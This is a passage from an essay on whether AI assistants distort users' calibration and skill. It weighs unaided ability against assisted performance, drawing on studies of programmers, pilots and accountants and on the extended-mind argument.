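The first two rows show the same changes, so readers cannot tell harm from benefit if a study reports only how much the gap moved. If users go from 60% confidence to 68% while their accuracy stays at 70%, their gap rises 8 points, from −10 to −2, and their self-knowledge improves. They may also delegate less, since each extra point on Maier and colleagues' confidence scale was associated with odds of asking for a complete answer that were about one-third as high.

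If calibration seems to recover between two delayed tests, the first test may have caused the recovery. An accountant who struggles through twenty questions alone may realise how much she has forgotten, and either study or lower her confidence before the next test. A study can check this by giving some participants only the later test. If they still show the full gap between confidence and performance, the first test produced the recovery in those who took both, which is useful to know because such a test is easy to give.

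The final row also has limits, because a result for one assistant and one task cannot rule out harm from another.

### Is unaided ability the right standard?

Performance without the assistant may be the wrong standard for people who will usually have one, yet all of these readings are based on it. Most accountants, for example, will have an assistant open whenever they answer a tax question, and nobody asks them to estimate how well they would do without a calculator. One developer in METR's study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Few people would be concerned if someone who regularly made that trip by car misjudged how fast they could walk it.

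Some philosophers make a more ambitious version of this argument. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* recounts a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto has a memory impairment and looks the address up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that both believe the museum is on 53rd Street even before they consult their memory or notebook. Their parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes, holds that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside the head. On this view, testing an accountant without her assistant measures a damaged version of the person, as testing Otto without his notebook would.

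The comparison works only if the resource is dependable and well integrated into the person's thinking. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* also states this condition. Otto's notebook returns what is written in it, so he can trust it without knowing anything about museums. An assistant composes a new answer each time, and some answers are wrong, so the accountant needs some knowledge of tax to know when to trust it.

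Koch points out that two people can produce identical work with AI and differ greatly in their ability to find mistakes in it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) provide some evidence in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, the assistant group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check an assistant's work. Some ways of using the assistant were associated with scores of 65% to 86%, and others with scores of 24% to 39%. But the programmers chose how to use it, and the six patterns of use were based on only about 26 people.

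The argument shows that some unaided skill still matters, but not that unaided calibration is the best measure. A more direct test would be to plant errors in some of the assistant's answers and ask accountants how likely each answer is to be right. An accountant who catches the errors is safe to rely on, even if she couldn't have written the answers herself and can't predict what she would score alone.

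Knowing how well one can work unaided matters more when the assistant may be unavailable. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* warns that workers whose skills have faded may be unable to take over when AI fails. Aviation has faced this problem for longer. Macnamara and colleagues describe pilots who had flown with a great deal of automation for most of their careers. Their hand-flying was rusty but largely intact, but they had trouble keeping track of the plane's position and recognising instrument failures. A pilot who knows she has these weaknesses can practise or ask for help. The argument is much weaker for an accountant, because an outage usually means she answers the client a day later.

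Some settings deliberately exclude AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for competitions and can use AI freely. The major contests forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. A programmer whose practice solutions pass at the first attempt because AI wrote them could easily mistake that record for skill, and not discover the mistake until the qualifying round of a contest.

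People also need to know how good they are at a task to decide whether to delegate it, though how much this matters depends on the assistant. Suppose an accountant believes she has a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, but the real figure is 60%. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, she will answer the question herself when she should delegate it. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, she should delegate either way, so her mistake makes no difference. Errors of self-assessment therefore matter less on routine questions as assistants improve. They matter most on questions where the assistant is weak and she is strong, and she has to judge both the assistant's ability and her own to identify those questions.

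Experience may not teach people when to use AI. In the third study by Yu and colleagues, people who first did a few simple tasks alone were no less likely than a control group to choose AI for the next ones. Some work is also worth doing oneself even when the assistant is better, because it builds skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that societies have coped with earlier technological change by developing new skills, and that records of AI use show finished work but not whether anyone is becoming more capable.

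The choice of standard matters most when people do better with the assistant and worse without it. In Trattner's framework, these are two results to report side by side, a current benefit and a later penalty, and that seems right for calibration too. A client mainly needs the accountant to know which of her assisted answers might be wrong. If the accountant is thinking of changing jobs or training a junior colleague, she also needs to know what she could do alone.
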